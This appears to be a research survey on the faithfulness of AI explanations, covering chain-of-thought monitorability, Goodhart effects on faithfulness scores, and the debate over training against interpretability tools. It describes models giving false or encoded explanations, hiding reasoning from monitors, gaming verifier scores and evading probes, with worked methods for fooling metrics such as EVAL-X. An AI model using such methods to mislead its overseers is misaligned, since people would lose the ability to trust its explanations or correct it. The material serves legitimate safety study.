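True reasons helped considerably. The harm from false ones is less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the false reasons did influence the observer, whose inferred rules mentioned fields from the false rule in 21.8 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance. The ten real decisions probably limited the harm, but a rejected loan applicant would have only one.

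RelP, a gradient-based method that does not use the model's written reasons, raised accuracy to 78.7 per cent for the models that stated a false rule. Developers can manipulate gradients too, but Zhong and colleagues manipulated only the text.

The researchers shaped these explanations deliberately by writing the false reasons into the training data. The result shows that one set of parameters can hold a rule for making decisions and an unrelated rule for explaining them. It also fits the agreement hypothesis of Guo and colleagues, because none of the false explanations named a field that the model used.

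### A correct reason may not be the reason used

Training can make an agent's explanations more accurate by an outside standard, but this does not show that they describe how the agent decided. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It has five possible reasons to speak, such as correcting a false statement or defining a term. Each synthetic conversation was built around one of these reasons, so the correct reason is known.

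The assistant was Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Before further training, the reason it wrote out agreed with the correct one at a rate of 0.378. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised this to 0.425. A second version, which earned a bonus when its decision depended on its reasoning, reached 0.474.

These figures come from comparing the stated reason with the conversation rather than with the model's computation, so a reason that fits the conversation may not be the one that led to the decision.

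Mendi and Bent looked for the reason inside the model with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to extract information from activations. At the end of the reasoning, the reason the probes found matched the stated reason more often than it matched the correct one. But the model had already written its reason by then, so the probes may have picked up that text. Most of the match was absent when the researchers probed the model before it began reasoning. They infer that the model constructs its stated reason while writing, and they warn against treating the higher agreement as greater faithfulness.

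The reasoning seemed to contribute to the decision. Before the model wrote anything, probes scored 0.66 at predicting whether it would speak, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the text of the conversation scored 0.63. After the model wrote its reasoning, the probes scored 0.98, which suggests that it decided while writing.

A common way to test whether the content of the reasoning affects the decision is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the decision changes. The decision often changed, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Interrupting the usual format was enough to push the model towards how it behaves without reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the originals than filler did, so the content had a modest effect of its own.

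The bonus used the cruder test, without the filler comparison, and did not increase the dependence it was supposed to reward. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards. The bonus may therefore explain little of the gap between 0.425 and 0.474.

Asking for reasoning also changed the policy. When Qwen answered directly, it spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke at only 23.2 per cent of them, but the share of good opportunities to speak that it missed rose from 2.6 to 57.9 per cent. The best policy came from training the model to answer directly, and this trained model made much worse decisions when the researchers asked it to reason. If a lender used such a model without reasoning and turned reasoning on only for an audit, the auditor would be reading explanations from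 what is effectively a different policy.

### Rewarding a model for disclosing what influenced it

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, published in July 2026, rewards a model for explanations that match its own behaviour rather than for giving a correct reason. The researchers added to a question either a random word or someone's opinion, such as a remark that a teacher believes the answer is A. The study counted an explanation as faithful, and rewarded the model for it, if it mentioned the insertion when the insertion changed the model's answer and left it out otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn the reward only half the time.

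The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. This correlation was close to zero before training. With training, it rose to 0.664 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.607 in Qwen3-8B for inserted opinions, and to 0.536 and 0.404 for random words. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to the other kind of insertion. The highest correlation there was 0.178, for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on opinions.

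The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models became much better at detecting influence, but often still denied it in their explanations. A model can therefore learn to recognise what affects its decisions and still leave it out of its explanations.

The reward also made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant. The researchers call this strategy risk-averse and note that it may remove context people need to oversee the model. For example, a lender's model could learn to mention group membership only when it mattered but stop explaining the roles of income and debt, which the reward does not check. The models did not seem to copy more of the question to make sure they mentioned the insertion.

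Before training, the researchers also labelled which insertions were influential, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. The correlation may therefore have risen partly because the model's decisions moved towards the old labels, rather than because its explanations became more faithful. Guo and colleagues also used fixed labels, but they penalised changes in behaviour and compared the explanations with the model's new decisions. The July study did not measure how much its models' decisions had changed.

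### How far models can control their written reasoning

In the examples so far, explanations changed because researchers trained models to explain or decide differently. A model might also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning without such training. Researchers can measure this ability separately from whether a model would use it to mislead someone.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply and kept failing, so misunderstanding does not explain the low scores.

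*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that models had less control over their chains of thought than over their final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" only 5 per cent of the time.

Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one seven-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut control by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning increased control slightly.

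A model's ability to follow style instructions is only a proxy for its ability to conceal a motive. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests cover a narrow range of instructions and could overestimate or underestimate that ability. It considered the risk low at the time and proposed tracking how well models control what they write as an early warning.

A less favourable result came in November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The March result for reinforcement learning therefore does not hold in general. It came from a single small model trained on mathematics.

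The November study also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text before further training did this better, and some changes in architecture also improved it. A model that can work out an answer internally depends less on writing down the decisive steps. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

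The effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability seems to depend on the training setup. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reasoning can become easier to monitor when training rewards answers a computer can check. Very hard training tasks brought negligible gains in monitorability compared with tasks of medium difficulty. Allowing longer contexts in training sometimes reduced these gains even when it improved performance.

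Developers can also affect the reasoning when they train only on final answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model rewarded for safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before their release and found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

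### Training reasoning to be informative about the answer

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to reverse the damage. In October 2026, researchers proposed an extra stage of training for this purpose, which Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise. It rewards reasoning that has high *mutual information* with the model's own output, meaning that the reasoning removes much of the uncertainty about what the output will be:

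I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the reasoning, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty in bits. If the lender's model approves half of all applicants, each decision has one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always lets a reader predict the decision with 90 per cent confidence leaves 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the decision.

The method needs no human labels. It also doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

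But high mutual information does not guarantee a faithful explanation. If the lender's model wrote only "this applicant will be refused" before every refusal, its reasoning would predict the decision perfectly without explaining it. A private code would score just as well, as it does when a selector and predictor are trained together. The improvement in monitoring suggests that another model could read at least some of the added information. But a monitor can predict an unsafe response without learning what caused it, just as an applicant could foresee a refusal and not know that group membership was the reason.

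## What happens when faithfulness scores become targets

Developers can use a faithfulness score to compare explanations, or they can train a model to raise it. Training is riskier because a score that tracks faithfulness among ordinary explanations may stop doing so once a developer or an agent works to raise it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also measures length and copied words, because a high score does not guarantee a good explanation.

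### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

- *Regressional*: The score contains error, so choosing the highest-scoring explanations also favours those with lucky errors. If quality and error are independent, average zero and have the same distribution, an explanation that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1.
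- *Extremal*: Optimisation reaches explanations unlike those on which anyone checked the score. Accuracy may be a fair guide to ordinary selections of pixels but not to a code that uses one pixel.
- *Causal*: An action raises the score without affecting quality. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.
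- *Adversarial*: An agent with different goals exploits the score.

When the model itself exploits the score, it is choosing to shape the explanations produced about it. The other three mechanisms require no intent to mislead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats its own models as too weak for adversarial strategies but describes it as plausible that later systems will be capable of them. The example about length also comes from this paper.

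Too much optimisation is not always harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, where it harms it. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how common very large gaps between score and goal are. If such gaps are common enough, the top scorers tend to have huge errors rather than high quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the error to depend on the goal and find that this does not change the nature of the effect when large values of both are rare. A hidden code is an example of a very large gap, since it can earn an almost perfect score while explaining nothing.

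### Raising a score without changing the explanation

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are by far the most widely used faithfulness scores, according to *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). Both depend only on the input, the explanation and the model's outputs, so a developer can search directly for the explanation that maximises them.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues changed how the model responds to incomplete texts and left the explanations unchanged. Their method resembles the two-rule classifier that fools LIME. A detector sorts each input into one of three kinds: a complete text, the words an explanation selected, or the words left over. For complete texts, the original model answers as usual. The altered model gives the predicted label a probability of 1 if the input contains only the selected words,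 and 0 if it contains only the leftover words.

In the earlier lending example, the agent assigned refusal a probability of 0.90 on the full form. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Altering the model raises sufficiency from −0.05 to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and comprehensiveness from 0.50 to 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, without changing the explanation or any decision on a complete form.

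The two scores now add up to 1, the highest possible total. The probability on the full input cancels out of the sum, leaving the probability on the selected words minus the probability on the rest.

Hsia and colleagues tested this on classifiers built from BERT, using the top 10 per cent of words as the explanation. The table shows the sum of the two scores for a set of film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Attention uses the weights the network applies when it combines information from different words.

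| Explainer | Films, original | Films, altered | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the altered model, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explainer had with the original model. The random row is identical for both datasets, which may be a copying error, but random words also scored higher on three other datasets. Most of the improvement on film reviews came from comprehensiveness. The original model was still 77.7 per cent confident on average with the selected words removed, so the researchers had plenty of room to lower that figure.

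Performance on complete texts did not change on these two datasets. On two others, it fell by up to 1.5 points for some explainers, presumably because the detector misclassified some complete texts as partial.

As with LIME and gradients, the developer exploits inputs that ordinary use never produces. This is shaping by design, although the developer distorts the evidence for an explanation's faithfulness, not the explanation itself.

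### Encoded explanations that pass EVAL-X

EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs so it cannot learn a private code. Hsia and colleagues tried to pass this test with selections that depended only on the predicted label. For each word in the training data, they divided its frequency in texts with that label by its frequency in other texts. They used the words in the review with the highest ratios as the explanation. They counted a code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 per cent below the predictor's.

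The predictor was right on 92.5 per cent of film reviews. The evaluator's accuracy rose with the length of the selection, from 61.5 per cent with one word to 77.6 per cent with five, 83.7 per cent with ten and 92.4 per cent with 100. EVAL-X therefore detected the code in the shortest selections but missed it in those of ten words or more. It missed the code only narrowly at ten words, where results varied by about five points between evaluators.

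A second method avoided this limit by using the evaluator itself. Anyone who can query the evaluator can try words from the review until one produces the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also tested a version without access to the evaluator, training four imitations of it and combining their votes. With a single word, the predictor was right 89.0 per cent of the time and the real evaluator 84.0 per cent.

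Unlike a full stop that stands for "positive", a code word with a high ratio, such as "masterpiece", is real evidence that a review is favourable, and the evaluator correctly treats it as such. The explanation is still misleading because the model may have based its prediction on other words. EVAL-X tests whether the selected words predict the label, not whether the model relied on them.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formally define this failure in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which features the explainer selected adds information about the label beyond the values of those features. Consider the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer could read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, and select "terrible" because that word signals a bad review more strongly. The selection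 then conveys the verdict on the film even though "terrible" describes the day.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But a limit on length may make that score unattainable, and EVAL-X can then rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. They showed this with four-patch images in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. An explainer that used the colour to pick the relevant picture, but showed only the picture, scored −0.41 (closer to zero is better). An explainer that always showed the same picture, and so did not encode, scored −0.61.

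When the researchers limited REAL-X to one patch, it learned the encoded explanation for every image. It had reliably selected the deciding feature in the tests by Jethani and colleagues, but those tests allowed it to select more than one feature.

Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the selection itself conveys, and it ranked both honest explanations above all the encoded ones in this test. They also used it on explanations by the language model Llama 3. Each review used one adjective for a day and another for a film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The researchers told the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective that was.

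Puli and colleagues suggest training explainers to maximise STRIPE-X. However, trained models have to estimate the score's penalty, and the researchers warn that poor estimates can produce wrong rankings. An explainer trained on the score might learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

### Training on one score and measuring others

Hsia and colleagues set out to beat particular scores, but ordinary training on a faithfulness score has had milder results. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains of thought for each question from three small language models and scored them with one faithfulness test. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

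Four of the tests alter the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. The first three changes should make a faithful model less confident in its answer, but paraphrasing should make no difference. Another test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

Preference training raised the target score in 29 of 30 cases, and imitation raised it in 26 of 30. Training on one of the four alteration tests improved the score on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. When the target was the test that inserts a mistake, the paraphrase score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model can raise its score on the mistake test by becoming more sensitive to the exact text of its reasoning, which may make it less stable when that reasoning is paraphrased. Training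 on the unlearning test improved other scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

Many other scores improved too, and accuracy mostly held up or rose, so these results are not simply a case of a score losing its meaning. But the scores do not measure one shared quality, and there is no agreed true measure of faithfulness to check them against. The gains were also small, averaging 0.02 for preference training on scales from −1 or 0 to 1. Stronger optimisation could have different effects.

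### Scoring an agent on the reasons it gives

*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an agent that could benefit from adapting its explanations to a score. The agent, a commercial language model called Solar Pro 3, designs prediction pipelines. In each proposal, it chooses the input features, model type and model settings, and states its reasons. A program runs the pipeline and reports the results, and a search algorithm recommends what kind of pipeline to try next. Solar Pro 3's parameters stay fixed, so it can adapt only through the feedback in its prompt.

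To check the reasons, the program negates each claim and reruns the pipeline. If the agent claims that a feature is important, the program removes that feature and retrains. If the claim is about the type of model or a setting, the program changes that instead. The claim-negation score is the average drop in performance:

score = (1/n) × sum of max(0, Q(P) − Q(P without C)) over the n claims

Here Q is the pipeline's accuracy, P is the proposed pipeline, and "P without C" is the version that contradicts claim C.

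The average gives the agent an incentive to make fewer claims. Suppose it makes eight claims about a loan-default model. Negating any one of four claims causes a drop of 0.04, and negating any of the other four has no effect. The score is 4 × 0.04 / 8 = 0.02. If the agent deletes the four claims that have no effect, the score rises to 4 × 0.04 / 4 = 0.04, although the pipeline is the same. Removing those claims might be an improvement, but the agent could also delete three of the four that matter and still score 0.04 with the one that remains.

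In practice, Lee and colleagues used a more complicated score. If the agent names three or more important features, the program removes some of them together and counts a single drop. It also caps each drop at 0.02 for pipelines with ten or fewer features. Deleting a claim may therefore have no effect on the score, and the worked example holds only for the simple formula.

### How much pressure the score exerts

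The search maximises accuracy plus λ times the claim-negation score. A low λ might give the agent almost no reason to adapt, in which case the absence of gaming would prove little. Lee and colleagues measure this with a *pressure ratio*:

ρ = average of (λ × score) over the proposals ÷ standard deviation of accuracy over the proposals

Suppose the score averages 0.02 and accuracy typically varies by 0.04 between proposals. With λ = 0.1, the ratio of the weighted score to the variation in accuracy is 0.002/0.04 = 0.05, so differences in accuracy dominate the search. With λ = 20, the ratio is 0.4/0.04 = 10, and doubling the score from 0.02 to 0.04 would count as much as a gain of 40 percentage points in accuracy.

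In the researchers' earlier set-up, ρ was only 0.007 to 0.089 across six tasks, partly because a rule reduced λ when accuracy was low. That set-up had therefore not really tested the score. The ratio ρ also does not count the score's influence on the choice of the final pipeline, where the system used it to break near-ties in accuracy.

Including the score in the objective seemed to do harm on one task, classifying product descriptions. Test accuracy was 67.5 per cent with the score and 79.4 per cent without it, and the test claim-negation score was also lower, at 0.056 against 0.163. This is puzzling because the pressure ratio was lowest on that task. In a later experiment, a version with no pressure from the score had a claim-negation score of only 0.069, so chance may explain much of the difference.

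### Why the agent did not cut its claims

Lee and colleagues then raised λ in steps to 20, with three runs per setting on each task. The pressure ratio reached 41.7 on an artificial dataset called Madelon and 63.7 on electricity prices, though the second figure is high partly because accuracy varied little on that task. At λ = 5, the score changed which pipeline came out best in 78 per cent of runs.

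The agent still did not make fewer claims. On data about German loan applicants, for example, it averaged between 10.6 and 12.2 claims per proposal, with no steady decline as λ rose. A different search algorithm with roughly twice as many proposals gave the same result. With 15 runs per task, however, the statistical tests could detect only strong trends.

To test whether the agent could shorten its lists, the researchers told it how the score worked and instructed it to make fewer claims. The number of claims fell on four of the six tasks, by 35 per cent for butterfly images, 34 per cent for electricity prices, 27 per cent for Madelon and 18 per cent for German loans. It hardly changed on the other two. For comparison, two batches of runs with identical settings differed by up to 11.4 per cent. The shorter lists did not consistently score higher on test data, so the experiment shows that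 the agent could cut its claims, but not that doing so would have raised its score.

Lee and colleagues call the failure to find the trick *largely structural*. The feedback gave the agent its accuracy and its score but never the number of claims it had made, and no run had more than 38 proposals. The agent would have had to infer the connection between claim count and score from a few noisy results. The grouping of feature claims would have made this even harder. An agent that received the claim count, or trained on thousands of examples, might behave differently.

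### Access to the checker before committing

In another experiment, the agent could test up to four features before submitting each proposal, and it used most of these tests. An honest agent would use them to correct its mistakes, but an agent could also use them to select claims that pass and leave out the rest. To detect this selection, Lee and colleagues looked for tasks where the agent made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed.

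The table compares agents without and with access to the tests. The final column uses data that played no part in the search.

| Task | Claims per proposal | Share that passed | Score on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5 → 10.3 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Madelon | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.188 → 0.095 |
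| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Butterfly images | 15.5 → 14.3 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.040 → 0.041 |

The German loans, breast cancer, Madelon and butterfly image tasks show the expected pattern, but most of those changes are no larger than the differences between identical runs. Only the drop in claims on Madelon and the rise in the pass rate on German loans are larger.

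The held-out score fell by at least half on three tasks, even though the pass rate on German loans improved. The scoring rules may explain part of the drop. All three final German loans pipelines produced with access to the tests had ten or fewer features, so the cap prevented them from scoring above 0.02, however good their claims were. The cap also affected two of the three Madelon pipelines but none of the pipelines they were compared with. It did not affect product descriptions, where the results varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

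Even a real decline would not show that the agent meant to mislead. A claim can pass a test partly by luck, and an agent that keeps the claims that pass will keep some lucky ones, which then do worse on new data. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers report the pressure ratio, count claims separately from the score, check whether the agent can perform the trick, and measure faithfulness on data the checker has not used.

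### A diagnostic that nobody trained on

A score can also become useless even when it is not a target. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of correct answers fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent because most responses no longer gave an answer in the required form. The answer had to come last, so the length limit may have cut it off as responses grew longer.

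The researchers monitored the model with a separate score from 0 to 1 for how lawyerly a response looked. Before training, scores on 84 test questions ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, almost every response scored about 0.99 and almost none was correct, so the score no longer helped distinguish good responses from bad. The reward did not include this score, but it did favor longer responses, and length largely determined the score.

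The score was not a good guide even before training, when high-scoring responses were slightly less likely to be correct. The result also comes from a single training run. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward it monitors. For example, if a lender rewards its model for long explanations, a faithfulness score that rises with length will improve during training whether or not the explanations become more faithful.

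## Does training an agent on its explanations corrupt them?

A developer who discovers a fault through an explanation will usually want to train it away. The lender, for example, might see that group membership has a large attribution and add a penalty on that attribution to the training objective. Many researchers expect this to spoil the explanation and leave the fault in place. Their argument has three premises:

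1. The explanation depends on something the agent can vary without changing how it behaves on its task.
2. A training signal that depends on the explanation reaches the agent.
3. Changing the explanation is easier than changing the behaviour.

If all three are true, training will tend to change the explanation.

The lender's formula shows how this could happen. It gives group membership a weight of −2, and suppose the penalty is 0.1 times the size of the gradient for that field, which comes to 0.2. The agent can lower the penalty by shrinking the weight by a fraction s. If the repayment records favour the original weight, this raises the prediction error, say by 0.15s². Alternatively, the agent can gradually replace *group* with the curve 3 × group² − 2 × group³, which leaves every decision the same but has no slope at 0 or 1. If t is the share replaced, from 0 to 1, training minimises

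0.15s² + 0.2(1 − s)(1 − t)

A linear agent cannot represent the curve, so t stays at 0. The minimum is then at s = 2/3, and the penalty removes two thirds of the discrimination by shrinking the weight from −2 to −0.67. A more flexible agent can reduce the total to zero with t = 1 and s = 0, which keeps all the discrimination but removes it from the map.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes parameters in whichever direction lowers the total fastest. If s and t change at equal rates, the weight first shrinks by about 30 per cent, because a small departure from the best fit adds very little to the total. As the curve's effect grows, the penalty shrinks, and fitting the repayment records brings the weight back to −2. So the same penalty makes one agent fairer but leads another to hide its rule.

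### What can vary while behaviour stays the same

The premise that explanations can vary separately from behaviour has plenty of support. For example, data leave much of a network's gradient undetermined. Evidence about tools that read a language model's internal states comes from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known oddity to test whether a tool finds it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and tuned each one until the quirk appeared about equally often. For each quirk, nearly all versions came within six percentage points of a reference version.

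They then applied an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, using prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second language model, which had no information about the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The researchers also trained another 96 models, called students, to imitate a quirky teacher's outputs.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
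|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| From a teacher that learned from example conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher that learned from documents containing the quirk | 21.7% |
| From a teacher that learned from pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

Students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, so frequency does not explain the gap. Chance in the order of the training data does not explain it either, since reshuffling the data made little difference in the one family where the researchers tried it. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers included them in the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards. Introducing quirks during original training is probably closer to how an unwanted habit would arise in practice.

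Nobody trained these models to evade the oracle, which played no part in their training. An explainer's findings can therefore depend on how an agent learned a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave a recognisable trace because the training text is stylistically unnatural, while a student learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. If so, some of the tools' earlier successes came from detecting traces of the training text.

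The result is limited evidence for the premise. An oracle that misses a quirk gives an incomplete account rather than a false one. The versions may also compute the quirk differently, in which case different explanations could be correct. The models had only about a billion parameters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should also keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking text and activations, and it says Szablewski and colleagues measured only the target behaviour. Differences in these other properties could explain part of the gap.

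The rankings were also inconsistent. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should make a quirk harder to find, substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons. It substantially raised accuracy in two others and made little difference in the remaining four. A developer could not use this study to predict how a given change in training would affect a given tool.

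### Reading, selecting and rewarding

The agent receives a signal from the explainer at every training step if the developer includes the explainer's output in the reward or the loss. It receives none if people only read the explanations, as when researchers train a natural language autoencoder on a frozen model.

Selection lies between these two. Suppose that 20 per cent of the lender's training runs produce a fair agent. An audit based on explanations passes 90 per cent of fair agents and 15 per cent of unfair ones. The lender trains agents without using the audit, discards those that fail, and deploys the first that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum post on how developers should use imperfect tests, analyses such cases with Bayes' rule:

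odds of fair, given a pass = (share of fair agents that pass ÷ share of unfair agents that pass) × odds of fair

The odds that an agent is fair are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 before the audit. Passing the audit multiplies them by 0.90/0.15 = 6, to 1.5, so the deployed agent is fair 60 per cent of the time. About 30 per cent of agents pass, so the lender needs three or four runs on average.

Now suppose the lender trains on the audit instead and every agent learns to pass. Passing then no longer distinguishes fair agents from unfair ones, and if training has only taught unfair agents to look fair, the deployed agent has a 20 per cent chance of being fair. But the penalty may also have made more agents fair. If 70 per cent are now fair, training on the audit works better than selection did. The post concludes that neither policy is always right, because the outcome depends on how much training improves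 the agents and how much it degrades the test.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but the post acknowledges that real runs share developers and ideas, so each failure is a reason to expect the next run to fail. Selection can also gradually turn into training. A lender that keeps adjusting a failed agent until it passes is searching for an agent that satisfies the audit, though more slowly than gradient descent would.

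Something similar can happen when people only read an explainer's output. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then improve their models against those tests. Misbehaviour they miss doesn't lead to new tests. Over several versions, an explainer used to catch misbehaviour can therefore influence which habits survive, even if it never enters a loss function.

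### The case against training on interpretability tools

Researchers disagree most about whether changing the explanation is easier than changing the behaviour. Much of this debate took place on internet forums in early 2026, after critics objected to the plans of Goodfire, a company that studies how to use interpretability in training.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of the objection. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". A penalty on detected bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but it also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". On this view, a developer should train only on an agent's final output and use the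 tools only to discover how the agent produced it. Byrnes considers the argument entirely correct for straightforward training of language models.

The objection is especially strong for tools that read an agent's internal activations. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing further to check. If the tool then stops detecting a fault, the developer can't tell whether the agent has improved or its activations have become misleading. One critic adds that companies tend to assume a useful method is harmless until someone shows otherwise, so they could do damage before anyone has evidence of it.

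### The case for trying it

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a February 2026 post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that this concern unfairly singles out one kind of signal, because all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Internal states may also let a developer specify things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because someone was watching.

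Nanda argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route. If an agent can do its task well only by defeating the tool, the tool has to be very robust. But if there is another good way, the tool only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. The lending example works this way. Suppose that other fields predict repayment almost as well as group membership does, so that the loss from dropping group membership falls from 0.15s² to 0.001s². Training would then shrink its weight almost to zero, and the records would pull it back so weakly that it might stay there for the rest of the run. The agent could still hide the rule as before, but it would gain much less by doing so.

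Both sides could accept a more general version of this point, that the damage training does depends on how easily the agent can hide the relevant information without impairing its own computation, and on how strong the pressure is. An agent that needs to represent an applicant's debt in order to predict repayment can't easily scramble that representation. But it can shift its gradient with respect to a field that only takes the values 0 and 1 without impairing its computation.

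The design of the signal may matter too. Nanda distinguishes a probe that stays fixed during training from one that developers refit every hundred steps or so. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works. Refitting during training blocks each evasion in turn, so it may teach the model to have no representations that any such probe can read. In the replies, a critic asks why a model that has always moved its information to another readable place would suddenly stop. Nanda answers that continual refitting puts far more pressure on the model's overall readability.

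It is also unclear whether a developer should let gradients pass through the tool or only add its score to a reward. With gradients, each update contains exact information about which internal changes would lower the score. A reward only makes whatever the agent did more or less likely, so Nanda finds it less worrying. Another participant expects the reward to be more of a problem, because evasion that the agent discovers by trial and error might work against many probes, while a gradient through one probe may break only that one. Nanda replies that researchers should settle the question by experiment.

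Nanda also doubts that training would either break every interpretability tool or leave them all intact. If simple probes stop working, activation oracles might still work. He does not think the tools are reliable enough yet to serve as a trusted final check. The inconsistent rankings in *The Model Organism Lottery* support his caution and make it harder to show that a tool is still accurate after training.

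### Whether gradient descent can find the loophole

Some researchers propose that when a developer puts an explainer in the loss, gradient descent must not find a way to fool it. This standard is easier to meet than proving that no agent could ever fool the explainer, which is probably hopeless for any current tool. People can also study gradient descent itself, and if they understood why it produced each change, they could see whether it was responding to the explainer as intended.

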